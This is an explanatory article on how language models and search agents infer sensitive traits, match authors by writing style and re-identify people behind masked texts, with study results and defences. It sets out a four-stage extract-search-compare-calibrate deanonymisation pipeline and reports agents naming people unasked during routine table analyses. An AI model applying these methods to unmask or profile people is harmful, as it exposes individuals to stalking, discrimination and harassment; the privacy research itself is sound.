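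Refusal rates have also changed since 2023. That year, Google's models declined 10.7% of Staab's requests, often apparently because a comment touched on a subject like domestic violence, and Anthropic's declined 2.8%. In Pagan's test, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to guess for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute, while Claude answered for 75% to 99%. However, refusals don't seem to be a dependable protection. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to identify who had given an interview, an arguably more intrusive task, and saw no refusals.

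### Ethnicity and dialect

Neither the Reddit study nor SynthPAI included ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation among its eight attributes. Accuracy on location is weak evidence of accuracy on ethnicity, yet their results are often cited as evidence about sensitive information in general.

A name is usually the best clue to ethnicity. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, used voter files from Florida and North Carolina in which people had stated their race. Language models inferred race from names with up to 84.7% accuracy on samples with equal numbers from each group, compared with 68.2% for an older method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods. Masking names therefore removes a lot of information about ethnicity, more than it removes about most other attributes. It would make little difference for Nora, because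 the remark about her grandmother suggests Armenian descent and the name "Bell" doesn't.

The evidence that models can infer race or ethnicity from text without names is mixed. Claude's accuracy on race in Pagan's test was 79%, but 78.7% of the authors were White, so labelling everyone White would have scored almost as well. The model recognised 96% of the White authors but only 17% of the Black authors, 22% of the Hispanic authors, and between 0% and 3% of each of the Asian, mixed-race and other groups. The nursing notes gave a much stronger signal, but a hospital stay produces far more text than a tweet, the classifiers had to choose between only two groups, and the notes were written by nurses about patients. There is no good published test of the case that matters most for web data, a long run of posts whose author has stated their own ethnicity.

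Dialect is an obvious cue to race, but much of the research on it was done without asking writers their race. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) matched tweets with census figures for the places they came from and used a model that learned which words went with which neighbourhoods. This is a reasonable way to find text in African-American English, but it doesn't measure how often someone could tell an individual writer's race, since many Black Americans don't tweet in that dialect and some other people do.

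A model can also react to dialect without being asked about race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same sentences in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. All 19 rated the vernacular versions as less professional, and 18 rated them as more toxic. If a company uses a model to sort applications or moderate posts, masking names doesn't remove this bias. When Pagan and colleagues asked three models to recommend posts, all three picked somewhat fewer by Black authors, although differences in topic, length and tone accounted for this in two of them.

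### Sexual orientation

There is very little evidence on how well current models infer sexual orientation from text. In the mental-health study, the clearest recent test, GPT-5.4 guessed orientation in only 43 of 240 chats, and 40 of those 43 guesses (93%) were right.

Forty-three simulated chats are too few to support a general claim. Most adults in a US health survey are also straight, so a program that always answered "straight" might have scored nearly as well. Assessing the privacy risk requires knowing how many of the gay and bisexual people a model identifies and how many straight people it mislabels. Real conversations may reveal more than these simulated ones did. GPT-5.4 found grounds to guess sexual orientation in 31.6% of transcripts of real counselling sessions, compared with 17.9% of the synthetic chats. Nobody could check the guesses about real clients, because the transcripts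 did not include the clients' own answers.

When an author's gender is clear, a mention of a same-sex partner is strong evidence of the author's sexual orientation, even without statistical inference. It is unknown whether a model can infer much about orientation when people don't mention partners, and accuracy figures for location or age shouldn't be used as an estimate.

### What a positive result is worth

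Even a good test for a rare attribute can produce mostly false alarms. If 5% of 1,000 authors have an attribute, and a test correctly flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity), the test will flag 45 authors who have the attribute and 95 who don't.

- Of the 50 people who have the attribute, the test flags 45.
- Of the 950 who don't, it wrongly flags 95.
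- Of the 140 people flagged, 45 have the attribute, which is 32%.

Calculating with odds gives the same answer. A positive result is nine times as common among people with the attribute as among people without it (90% versus 10%), so it raises the odds that someone has the attribute from 1:19 to 9:19.

If half the authors had the attribute, the same test would be correct for 90% of the authors it flagged. Results from samples with equal numbers in each group, like Dasanaike's, therefore make a method look more trustworthy than it would be for a small minority in the general population. To be correct for 90% of the authors it flags when only 5% have the attribute, the test could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 authors without it, a specificity of about 99.5%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a program that never flags anyone is correct for 95% of people.

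More text can help. A second positive result from unrelated posts would raise the probability from 32% to 81% if its errors were independent of the first result's. Running the same model twice on the same posts doesn't provide independent evidence, since it will probably repeat the same mistake.

Unreliable inference can also harm the 95 people whom the test wrongly flags. Someone falsely labeled gay may be prosecuted where being gay is a crime, or thrown out by their family. An insurer that wrongly infers an illness may charge the person more. People seldom know that such a label exists, so they can't correct it, and those who do know may have to disclose the true information to deny it.

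Despite its errors, the list is still useful to someone who wants to harass a minority. It contains 45 of the 50 people who belong to the group, and a person on it is more than six times as likely to be a member as a person picked at random. The harasser may not care that the other 95 people on the list don't belong to the group.

### Whether authors chose to reveal it

One objection is that these inferences only repeat what people chose to publish. Nora wrote "my wife" on an open forum, so presumably she doesn't mind if her neighbours know. The Reddit data partly supports this objection, because about three-quarters of Staab's labels were at the two easiest levels, where people had stated or nearly stated the fact.

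People are bad at judging what their words give away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from SynthPAI and asked which of eight attributes a reader could infer. The participants did only a little better than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the text to hide the attribute. They succeeded in 28% of cases, even with the advantage of knowing what to hide, which someone writing an ordinary post doesn't have. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, probably because rewording a sentence usually keeps the fact that gives the author away. Making the details vaguer worked better.

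Agreeing to share one remark also doesn't mean agreeing to have it combined with others. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what people tell a chatbot can reveal things they don't expect when combined with their other disclosures. Someone may mention a shift pattern in one thread, a prescription in another and a church in a third, each for a different audience, and only a reader with the whole history sees all three.

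The objection also doesn't apply to people who wrote nothing. The patients in the nursing notes had no say in how the nurses described them, and Nora, not her grandmother, told the forum which language her grandmother speaks.

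## Writing style as an identifier

Even if a publisher masked every fact about Nora in her post, including her town, job, wife and grandmother, her writing style would remain. People differ in how often they use words like "so" and "though", where they put commas and which words they misspell, and they tend to carry these habits from one text to the next. Someone who has other texts by Nora can compare them with the masked post. Measuring such habits is called stylometry, and working out who wrote a text is called authorship attribution.

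The modern method of identifying authors by writing style dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist* papers, essays from the 1780s in support of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had both claimed the same twelve essays. Hamilton used "upon" often and Madison hardly ever, and counts of small words like this indicated that Madison wrote all twelve.

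### From a text to a match

An attribution program first needs features, things it can count in any text. The most useful are habits that a writer hardly notices and that don't depend on the subject. Function words such as "the", "but" and "because" work well, since they appear in every text. Short character sequences like "n't" or "ise" capture contractions, word endings and British spelling. Programs also count punctuation marks and repeated misspellings such as "definately".

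The program then turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers recording how often each feature occurs, and measures how far apart the vectors are. Suppose a hospital receives an anonymous 2,000-word complaint about staffing, and its managers have many emails from two nurses, Nora and Paul. The frequencies in this made-up comparison are per 1,000 words. The spread is the standard deviation of each frequency among all the hospital's staff. Each distance is the gap between a nurse's frequency and the complaint's, divided by the spread.

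| Feature | Complaint | Nora | Paul | Spread | Nora's distance | Paul's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 48 | 52 | 60 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "so" | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "because" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Commas | 62 | 56 | 44 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "n't" | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | | | | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Dividing by the spread keeps commas from outweighing the other features just because they are so common. The literary scholar John Burrows published a measure of this kind, called Delta, in 2002. Nora's writing is much closer to the complaint than Paul's, although "because" points to Paul. A single feature is weak evidence, usually providing less than one bit of information, so real programs use hundreds or thousands of features.

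If a third nurse wrote the complaint, this program would still name Nora. A safer program gives no name unless the smallest distance is low and clearly below the next smallest. Its operators can set both thresholds by testing it on texts whose authors they know, including some by people who aren't on the candidate list.

### A hundred thousand blogs

Stylometry was long used to choose among a few possible authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested it on 100,000 blogs. They removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program try to find the blog they came from. The program used about 1,200 features, excluding words that would reveal the topic, and compared the posts with an average of 20 others by each author.

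Narayanan reported the main results in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess. The right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time, which helps an investigator who can check 20 people by hand.

When the program could abstain, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, but it correctly identified half as many authors. Out of every 1,000 authors, it would name about 125, about 100 of them correctly. Its confidence measure was very similar to the one Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on Netflix ratings, which compares the best match with the runner-up.

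### Learned style embeddings

Newer systems learn what to measure. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts the network until texts by the same author get similar lists. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning. LISA, which Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, used on bloggers, is easier to read. It produces 768 numbers between 0 and 1, each the estimated probability that a text has some trait, such as simple language or a negative tone. The program compares two texts, a and b, by the angle between their lists:

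cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, and lower the more they differ.

Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, built a stronger, two-stage system. A language model with 12 billion parameters embeds every text and picks the 100 closest to the anonymous one. A second model then compares the anonymous text with each of those 100 and reranks them. The researchers trained the first model on pairs of texts by nearly 200,000 authors, after masking names, phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. They did this partly to stop the system relying on such easy clues, so masking helped to make it better at identifying authors.

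The test used two collections with tens of thousands of candidate authors. In one, where the texts had a median length of 581 words, the system's top eight results included a text by the right author 48.3% of the time. In the other, where the median was 206 words, the rate was 68.4%. The best earlier system reached 26% and 34%. The test was easier than real life in one way, because the right author was always among the candidates and the system never had to abstain.

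### When topic passes for style

A program can do well on a badly designed test without learning anything about style. Suppose that in both the sample texts and the test, Nora writes only about nursing and Paul only about fishing. A program that looks for the word "trout" will get every answer right. But if Paul writes a complaint about a hospital, the program will attribute it to Nora because it doesn't mention trout.

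The usual remedy is to test the program on topics absent from its training data. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that this often fails because the training and test topics overlap. Texts about fishing and boating, for example, share a lot of vocabulary, which can inflate the scores.

Agarwal and colleagues used a much stricter test. The system might be given an author's anonymous instructions for making a curtain tie-back and have to find the same author's news report on an earthquake. The candidates included other people's craft instructions and news reports. Two ordinary search methods that match texts by content ranked the right author in the top eight at most 0.7% of the time, so topic can't explain the system's results.

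Training the second model only on wrong answers similar in topic to the anonymous text caused the opposite problem. The model learned to reject anything on the same topic, and its score on the longer texts fell to 34.8%, below the 42.1% that the first stage achieved alone.

### Authors a language model already knows

All these methods need writing samples from each candidate. Habib and colleagues also tested language models without samples, giving them a blog post and a list of 15 author labels. The best model was right 8.0% of the time, hardly better than the 6.7% expected from guessing, because a label contains no information about how someone writes. A real name can provide that information if the model's training data included the person's work.

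In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished draft (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, The Argument). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, though the book may have been in the model's training data. The model couldn't name Piper's friends who had published little. In one case it named two other members of the private chat group where the text came from, so even a wrong answer can reveal people the writer knows.

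In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran a far larger test in autumn 2026. They asked models to identify an author from a single text, without web search, writing samples or a list of candidates. The largest set was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Fable also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 new Reddit comments.

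The models mostly recognised people who write a lot. Fable correctly named the writer for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, and for 2% of comments by users with none. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer for none of the 91 stories whose authors it rated as unknown to it. A model would probably fail to identify Nora if the porch post were her only writing online. Her employer, however, could compare the post with years of her emails, and wouldn't need a model that already recognised her writing.

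Fable's confidence scores make it more dangerous than its average accuracy suggests. On the public texts, it was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, which it did for a quarter of its answers. Someone who kept only those answers would still have about four-fifths of the names Fable got right. The 2012 program lost half of its correct answers to reach a similar precision. Users would have to set this threshold separately for each model, since DeepSeek reported the highest confidence and had the lowest accuracy.

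These results reflect topic as well as style, because the models also saw what each author had written about. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Opus could name a co-author of 12% from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Full papers also contain citations, and authors often cite themselves. When public peer reviews cited the reviewer's own work, Fable named the reviewer 80% of the time, compared with 17% for other reviews. Whether style or content reveals the author hardly matters to an outsider, but it matters to anyone who hopes to hide by changing their style.

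A match in writing style also doesn't prove authorship. Desai and colleagues had Opus imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. Among 166 users who were very familiar to the model and whom it had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to 74. Someone could therefore write a post that a model would attribute to another person.

### What makes matching harder

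Authors are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit experiment from *Keep It Private* (2024), in which the right author was in the top eight 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with sixteen. In the 2026 paper's own test on 250 Reddit users, eight posts were enough to put the right author in the top eight every time. Consistent user numbers like AOL's link each person's posts. Removing the numbers would make re-identification harder, but nobody could then use the data to study how a person's posts change over time.

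Changing genre also weakens the match. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found that the best methods of the time did worse when the known and anonymous texts came from different kinds of site. Narayanan's team had seen this with about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person. Matching one blog to the other worked about 12% of the time, compared with 20% for posts from the same blog.

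Identifying an author gets harder as the list of candidates grows, though Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy fell only gradually. A short list can help a lot. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Its highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

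Authors are hardest to identify when they use AI to write their text. A detector flagged 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for only 1–4% of those.

### Hiding a style

The simplest defence is to write differently on purpose. According to Narayanan's 2012 post, this appeared to be enough to defeat the program. But it is hard to keep up across years of posts, and it can't help people whose texts are already in a dataset.

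Software can rewrite those texts instead. One older technique, back-translation, translates a text into another language and back. According to *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025), this changes style effectively but can shift the meaning and produce unnatural phrasing.

A language model can also paraphrase a text. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less recognisable while keeping the content, then had models name the author again:

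| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Language-processing papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Wording evidently identified many of the reviewers. The papers were nearly as easy to attribute as before, presumably because their content identified the authors. Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Shokri (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, found that rewriting worked either well or badly for most users.

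Rewriting each post separately leaves habits that an attacker can detect by analyzing the posts together. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues' method generates several versions of every post, then chooses the combination that looks least like the same person's other posts and most like other people's. With sixteen rewritten posts from each of 250 bloggers, an attacker's top eight guesses included the right blogger 61% of the time, compared with 94% for the rewriting method from *Keep It Private* and 84% for another method, JAMDEC. This is an improvement, but random guessing would succeed only 3% of the time.

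The rewritten Reddit posts kept the original sentiment in about 84% of cases. In the examples Ma and colleagues checked by hand, the rewritten posts also kept the main events, while JAMDEC's versions often lost essential information and those from *Keep It Private* sometimes contained broken words.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, wanted to release forum posts that still sounded like students. Their program summarises a post, then rewrites it in the style of other students who write similarly. The rewritten posts were harder to match to their writers than the originals for all three attack programs they tried. Classifiers trained on the rewritten posts scored at most 1.8 points lower than classifiers trained on the originals.

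On posts from one large university, ordinary paraphrasing protected the authors better than the more elaborate method and lowered the classifier's performance by only 0.4 points. The elaborate method is therefore hard to justify there unless the student tone matters, as it does for a teaching assistant that has to understand how students write. The elaborate method also doesn't remove names or other personal details, so the publisher still has to mask those separately.

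## How search-capable AI agents name the person behind a masked text

The models that Desai and colleagues tested could not look anything up, so they mostly recognised people who had written a lot. A model with web search can also find people it has never come across. Given Nora's masked post, it could look for staff pages, wedding notices and local news that fit what she wrote, read them, and use them to choose its next search. This makes it an agent, meaning software in which a language model uses tools and chooses its own next step.

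*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example of how little information an agent may need to identify someone. A researcher posts a screenshot of an email from a security conference accepting their first paper, with the personal details masked. In another post they praise the food near campus, and the site shows which city they are posting from. That city has only one university, and the conference lists its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. No single source identifies the researcher, but together they narrow the candidates to first authors from that university.

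### The stages of an attack

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the work into four stages, following the outline of the attack on Netflix ratings:

1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and lists the facts that might help to identify them.
2. Search. The program looks for people who fit those facts, on the web or in a collection of profiles.
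3. Compare. A language model checks the most promising candidates against the posts and picks one, or none.
4. Calibrate. The program gives the match a confidence score and withholds the name if the score is too low.

From Nora's post, the first stage would describe the writer as a children's nurse in Alder Falls with twelve years' experience, a wife and an Armenian-speaking grandmother. If the search found two children's nurses and one had qualified only four years ago, the comparison would rule that one out. If both fitted equally well, a well-calibrated program would name neither.

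Narayanan and Shmatikov could skip the first stage because Netflix's ratings were already in a table. Language models have made that stage easy for forum posts.

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on the open web using 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check their identities. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, user names and personal web links. The agent then had to identify each person.

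The agent named 226 of the 338 targets correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for about a quarter. Its recall (the share of all targets it named correctly) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25–52% and precision was 72–90%.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to stay anonymous, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. The masking also left in employers, universities and the names of acquaintances. The 67% is therefore too high for a typical anonymous account, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They expect wrong answers to be no more common on ordinary profiles, because a good program gives no name when it has little evidence. Precision would still drop if the agent found fewer of its targets. If it kept naming the wrong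 person for 25 profiles in 338 but found only 10% of its targets, 58% of its answers would be right.

### Searching a list of 89,000 accounts

An agent on the open web depends on a search engine that nobody outside the company can examine, so Lermen and colleagues also ran their four stages on fixed lists. In the largest test, a model first removed direct identifiers from about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The program then searched those accounts for the ones belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. A stalker or an employer who knows someone's name and wants to read their anonymous posts would face the same task.

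| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching on 332 attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity of profiles | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the full program found about 445 of the 987 accounts and made four or five mistakes. Similarity search alone was good at shortlisting the right account but often didn't rank it first, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist.

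The Netflix method did so badly partly because it was built for ratings but had to work with cities, employers and programming languages. Lermen and colleagues also ran a fairer test, on film discussions. They took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the main film forum and in smaller ones, treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts, and kept only what each person had said about films. At 99% precision, the Netflix method linked nobody and the new method linked 2.8% of users. The new method did much better when the two accounts had more films in common. At 90% precision, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

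Recall fell slowly as the list of accounts grew. At 90% precision, the program found 68.3% of its LinkedIn targets among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to about 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. The 27% estimate is highly uncertain because 100 million accounts is over a thousand times more than they tested, and Rocher and colleagues showed that accuracy doesn't always fall so steadily.

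### When the person isn't on the list

Every target in those tests had an account on the list. In practice, many people have no second account to find, and a program can still name someone for them. Precision then depends on four quantities:

precision = m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of targets who are on the list. The program names a share r of them correctly and a share w wrongly. It also names somebody for a share f of the targets who aren't on the list, and all of those answers are wrong.

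Suppose r is 45% and both w and f are 1%. For 1,000 targets, the formula gives:

| Targets on the list | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

The same program is excellent in the first case and mostly wrong in the last. An attacker usually doesn't know which case applies.

Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an older and a newer account, a year apart, to test whether a program could match the two. They used 5,000 targets with a match among 10,000 candidates and 5,000 without one. They report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a program could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

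That claim is much weaker than it sounds. Among 10,000 targets there would be one person to find, and the program would find that person 9% of the time. To keep 90% precision, it could give only about one wrong name per million targets. A test on 5,000 people can't establish an error rate that low. The program must have named nobody by mistake in that test, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, in which case nearly all of its answers would be wrong.

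### Interviews, searches and chats from real people

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. A month later, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University reported that an agent could match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li tried this on 24 interviews and identified six people. Their agent processed 33 interviews and named 11 people. Nine of those identifications seemed right, and the other two conflicted with the transcripts.

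Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six of the scientists. Neither team published the names, so readers can't tell whether they are the same six. In one case, the interviewee's remarks about how to do research nearly matched the wording of a public profile.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews. A first run produced a confident answer for 124, but 60 of those answers named the published dataset itself and three named organisations. They then repeated the search and kept a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person. This left 43 people, or 3.4%. Scientists were more exposed than the rest.

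Anthropic hasn't published the interviewees' names, so these counts are all uncertain. A model can make the same mistake three times, especially if a co-author's profile fits the interview as well as the interviewee's does. But Wen and Li mostly used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have found more people.

Ko and colleagues also used AOL's 2006 search logs. They picked 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, leaving out any in which users had searched for their own names. An agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public sources. That rate isn't typical, since the team chose promising histories. But the logs had been public for almost twenty years by then, and AOL had no way to recall the copies. A masked dataset that seems safe to publish today could likewise be exposed by tools developed over the next twenty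 years.

Ko and colleagues tested their agent on 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, chosen from a collection of 1,916 for their relevance to privacy. The agent could name only one person. The researchers could check that the name was right because the conversations came from at most 12 users in their own circle. The other chats narrowed the possibilities only to a broad group.

### Names that nobody asked for

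An agent can also identify people while working on another task. In one scenario from Ko and colleagues, a company wants to know whether customers who write reviews spend more, so it gives an agent a table of known customers and a table of anonymous reviewers. The agent has to compare the tables to answer the question, and in doing so it may report that a particular reviewer is a particular customer.

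Ko and colleagues built 60 pairs of tables like this. Each table had ten records, and exactly one person appeared in both. They gave each model the same tables with different requests and counted how often it pointed out the shared person:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 24 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 29 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
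| Find a particular person | 43 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

Real companies' tables have thousands of rows and many near-duplicates, so these rates would probably be lower in practice. The results still matter for the many organisations that hold pseudonymised data and forbid staff to re-identify it, because an analyst could follow that rule and still receive a name in an AI agent's answer.

An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate in the ordinary analyses from 77% to 7%, while its task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. When the request was to find a particular person, the instruction cut Claude's task completion from 99% to 45%, but GPT-5's only from 87% to 82%.

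### A test with known answers

Wen and Li wanted a test in which they knew every interviewee's identity but exposed no one's private life. They found 822 people who had answered public questions on Reddit under their own names, and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview with each of them about using AI at work. The interviews hinted at employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed direct identifiers that had slipped through. Volunteers who tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones were right 49.3% of the time.

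The researchers tested 15 configurations, each combining a model and an amount of reasoning, with or without web search. They blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Two of these used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards.

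The agents' main difficulty was finding the person. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agents gave the right answer 91.2% of the time, but even with the best configuration, the name appeared for only 53.3% of the interviews. Someone with no web page that matches their interview is therefore fairly safe from this kind of search, however capable the model is.

Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named 15–28% of the people without search, from what they had learned in training. When Kimi K3 could search, it often did so to check a guess. In 22.4% of the interviews, it searched for the person's name before any result had mentioned it and went on to give the right answer. When Wen and Li ran those interviews again without search, Kimi K3 was still right in 81% of them. Taking a page off the web wouldn't help much in such cases, because the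 model has already learned what was on it.

The agents could propose several names per interview, and most were wrong. But for the six strongest configurations with search, counting only names the agents rated "high" or "very high" confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

Exposure varied widely by profession. Averaged over all configurations, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Universities publish who works on what, and few people share a research topic. An actor's credits are also public, but the rest of the cast shares them.

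### How exposed ordinary people are

The difference between 48% and 3.4% is largely due to whom the researchers tested. The 822 people had sought attention online, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads or professors. The facts in their interviews came from public web pages, so they could be found online, at least when the researchers collected them. Most of Anthropic's interviewees were interviewed about their working day, and many probably have no web page describing it.

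People in court rulings seem to be even harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which language models often identified people from Wikipedia text, but even the best models did poorly on anonymised court decisions. Wikipedia covers people whom many others have written about, whereas most parties to a lawsuit have never been in the news, and the ruling may be the only public account of their dispute. Given the study's age, its results are weak evidence about today's agents, particularly for cases that the press covered.

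Nora's case is somewhere in between. A stranger's agent could name her only if enough of the facts in her post also appeared on public pages.

### What masking and other changes achieve

For their tests of defences, Wen and Li used 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had got right, so the agents' accuracy was high to begin with. They tried several ways of changing the text, and one that changed only the agent's instructions:

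| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Kimi K3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Paraphrasing identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Removing identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
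| Telling the agent to protect privacy | none | 21.6% | 7.0% |

Presidio, a tool that many dataset builders use, did the masking. At least one agent still named the person behind 85.3% of the masked interviews, and Kimi K3 alone reached the same rate. Reviewers had already removed people's names, so Presidio had little left to find. The agents relied on ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a number of years. Nora's "children's nurse for twelve years" is one example of this kind of phrase.

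Wen and Li trained a small language model to find the identifying passages, using records of earlier attacks that included what the agents had searched for and found. Removing the passages it marked worked far better than masking, but also removed about six times as much text, which may account for some of the difference. Several groups have started building anonymisers to defend against agents like these.

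Inserting false details reduced the agents' accuracy about as much and took a third of the editing. In 44 of the 143 interviews, no agent could any longer name the person. But the program that inserted the false details had a list of true facts about each person, which a publisher of real interviews wouldn't have. Some agents also noticed that a detail didn't fit, put it down to a transcription error, and named the right person anyway. False details will also mislead researchers who study the interviews. Wen and Li didn't measure how useful the interviews were after any of these changes.

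The privacy instruction looks best on average, but its effect varied by model. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half of the people, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly better at naming people with the instruction than without it. Among the responses that withheld a name, 37% came after the agent had seen the correct name in its search results, and 58% described the person anyway, with details such as occupation and institution. A company can use such an instruction to keep its own agents from naming people by accident, but an attacker can leave it out.

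AI companies could also watch for people who use their models to re-identify others. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about that, because honest users also ask models to summarise, search and rank. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of user data, which would at least slow attacks on whole forums.

### From a name to a dossier

On 5 December 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab published a story about an AI agent that had uncovered affairs, hidden relatives and the owners of anonymous accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*). The story is based on *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that study starts from a person's name and enough information to tell them apart from others with the same name. The study is therefore evidence of what someone could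 learn about Nora after identifying her as the author of a masked text, but not evidence that an agent can identify her from the text.

The agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each. The median participant estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce an equivalent dossier. The agent worked out one man's home address from the domain name of his family's email, although as far as he knew, his home address appeared nowhere online.

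Paleka and colleagues also compared the agent with professional investigators. Antipov reports that three of them spent about four hours on each of seven volunteers and answered 55% of 88 questions, at an average of $284 per person. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70. However, the investigators could work only online, whereas they would normally also interview people and visit neighbourhoods.

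One volunteer planted false information, but it didn't protect him. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, the information included an invented girlfriend thanked in a research paper and a wrong birth year on social media. The agent reported that the volunteer seemed to be obscuring his details on purpose. Checking on the girlfriend added 5% to the cost.

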